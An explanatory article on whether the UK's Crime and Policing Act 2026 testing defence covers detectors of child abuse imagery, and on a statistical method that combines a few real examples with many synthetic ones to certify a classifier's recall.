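
More companies may soon need to measure how well detectors of abuse imagery work. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom's final rules will require large platforms to detect abuse material in public posts, including material that nobody has catalogued. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

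The wording of the UK's new testing defence probably doesn't cover detectors. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows ministers to create a defence for people they authorise to carry out "technology testing activities". The Act defines these as activities in the course of, or in connection with, testing whether a technology may have been made to create prohibited material, or whether someone may use it to do so. A company that ran its detector on a collection of abuse images would be testing how well it sorts images, not whether it can create them.

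The law was meant to let developers test image generators. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that companies were legally blocked from such tests, or ran significant legal risks, and so could not verify whether their safeguards worked. That reasoning may extend to testing some classifiers. If an authorised developer tests a generator that has a filter on its output, measuring how many prohibited images get past the filter is arguably part of the test. The developer would then learn the filter's recall on images from that generator, but recall on photographs or on images from other generators could be quite different.

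The question is theoretical for now, because the Act only gives ministers the power to create a defence. They still have to write regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and they do not appear to have made any yet. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, planned to work with the Home Office on the conditions for testing. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* lists AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Until regulations change this, a company that wants to know its detector's recall on real abuse imagery has to ask an organisation that is already allowed to hold such imagery.

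### Combining a few real examples with many synthetic ones

A custodian may be able to offer only a few suitable examples. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add synthetic data to a small real sample while keeping a limit on the risk of error. This approach extends a 2025 method that applied to one kind of statistical prediction.

Suppose a developer wants to certify that a classifier's recall is above 80%, and the police can test it on 20 real positives. The developer also has 1,000 synthetic ones. The method runs the same statistical test three times:

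1. on the 20 real examples, with a 5% limit on the chance of certifying a classifier that doesn't deserve it;
2. on the real and synthetic examples together, also with a 5% limit;
3. on the 20 real examples again, with a looser limit of 10%.

The developer certifies the classifier if it passes the first test, or if it passes both the second and the third. If the usual limit is α and the looser one is α + ε, the chance of a wrong certification is at most α + ε, however bad the synthetic data are. Bashari and colleagues describe ε as the extra risk a developer accepts in order to use synthetic data. The better those data match the real ones, the closer the chance of a wrong certification stays to α.

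A classifier with a recall of exactly 80% would catch all 20 real examples 1.2% of the time, and at least 19 of them 6.9% of the time. A classifier therefore has to catch all 20 to pass the first test, but only 19 to pass the third. One that catches only 18 fails, whatever its score on the synthetic examples. For a good classifier with 95% recall, the chance of certification rises from 36% under the first test to as much as 74% under the third.

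In one experiment, Bashari and colleagues used 10 real proteins and 1,000 synthetic ones to decide which parts of a predicted protein structure to withhold as unreliable. With the real proteins alone, the method withheld all of one structure. With the synthetic ones added, it withheld 85.6% of that structure and wrongly accepted about 7%, which was above the 5% target but below the 10% limit.

They also found that synthetic data can look good and still be a poor guide. Generated pictures of Siberian huskies appeared high quality, but when they used only these pictures to set how many possible labels an image classifier should list, the list included the right label about 60% of the time, against a target of 95%.

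Rare-harm detectors are an awkward case for this method. If the synthetic test examples come from the same process as the training positives, the classifier will nearly always do well on them and pass the second test. The result then depends only on the third test, and the developer has in effect accepted a 10% risk of error instead of 5%. The guarantee still holds, but the synthetic data have contributed nothing. Examples from a new source would make the second test more demanding. Bashari and colleagues also suggest first comparing the error on real and synthetic data, and dropping the synthetic data if the two differ significantly. With 20 real examples, that comparison would detect only a large difference.

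The guarantee also requires that the real examples be independent draws from the population the developer cares about. Twenty images from one offender's computer don't qualify, and neither do 20 old cases if the material in circulation has changed. The underlying test has to be valid by itself, and the developer has to choose both error limits in advance. A developer with no real examples can't pass the first or third test, so no amount of synthetic data would be enough to certify the classifier.
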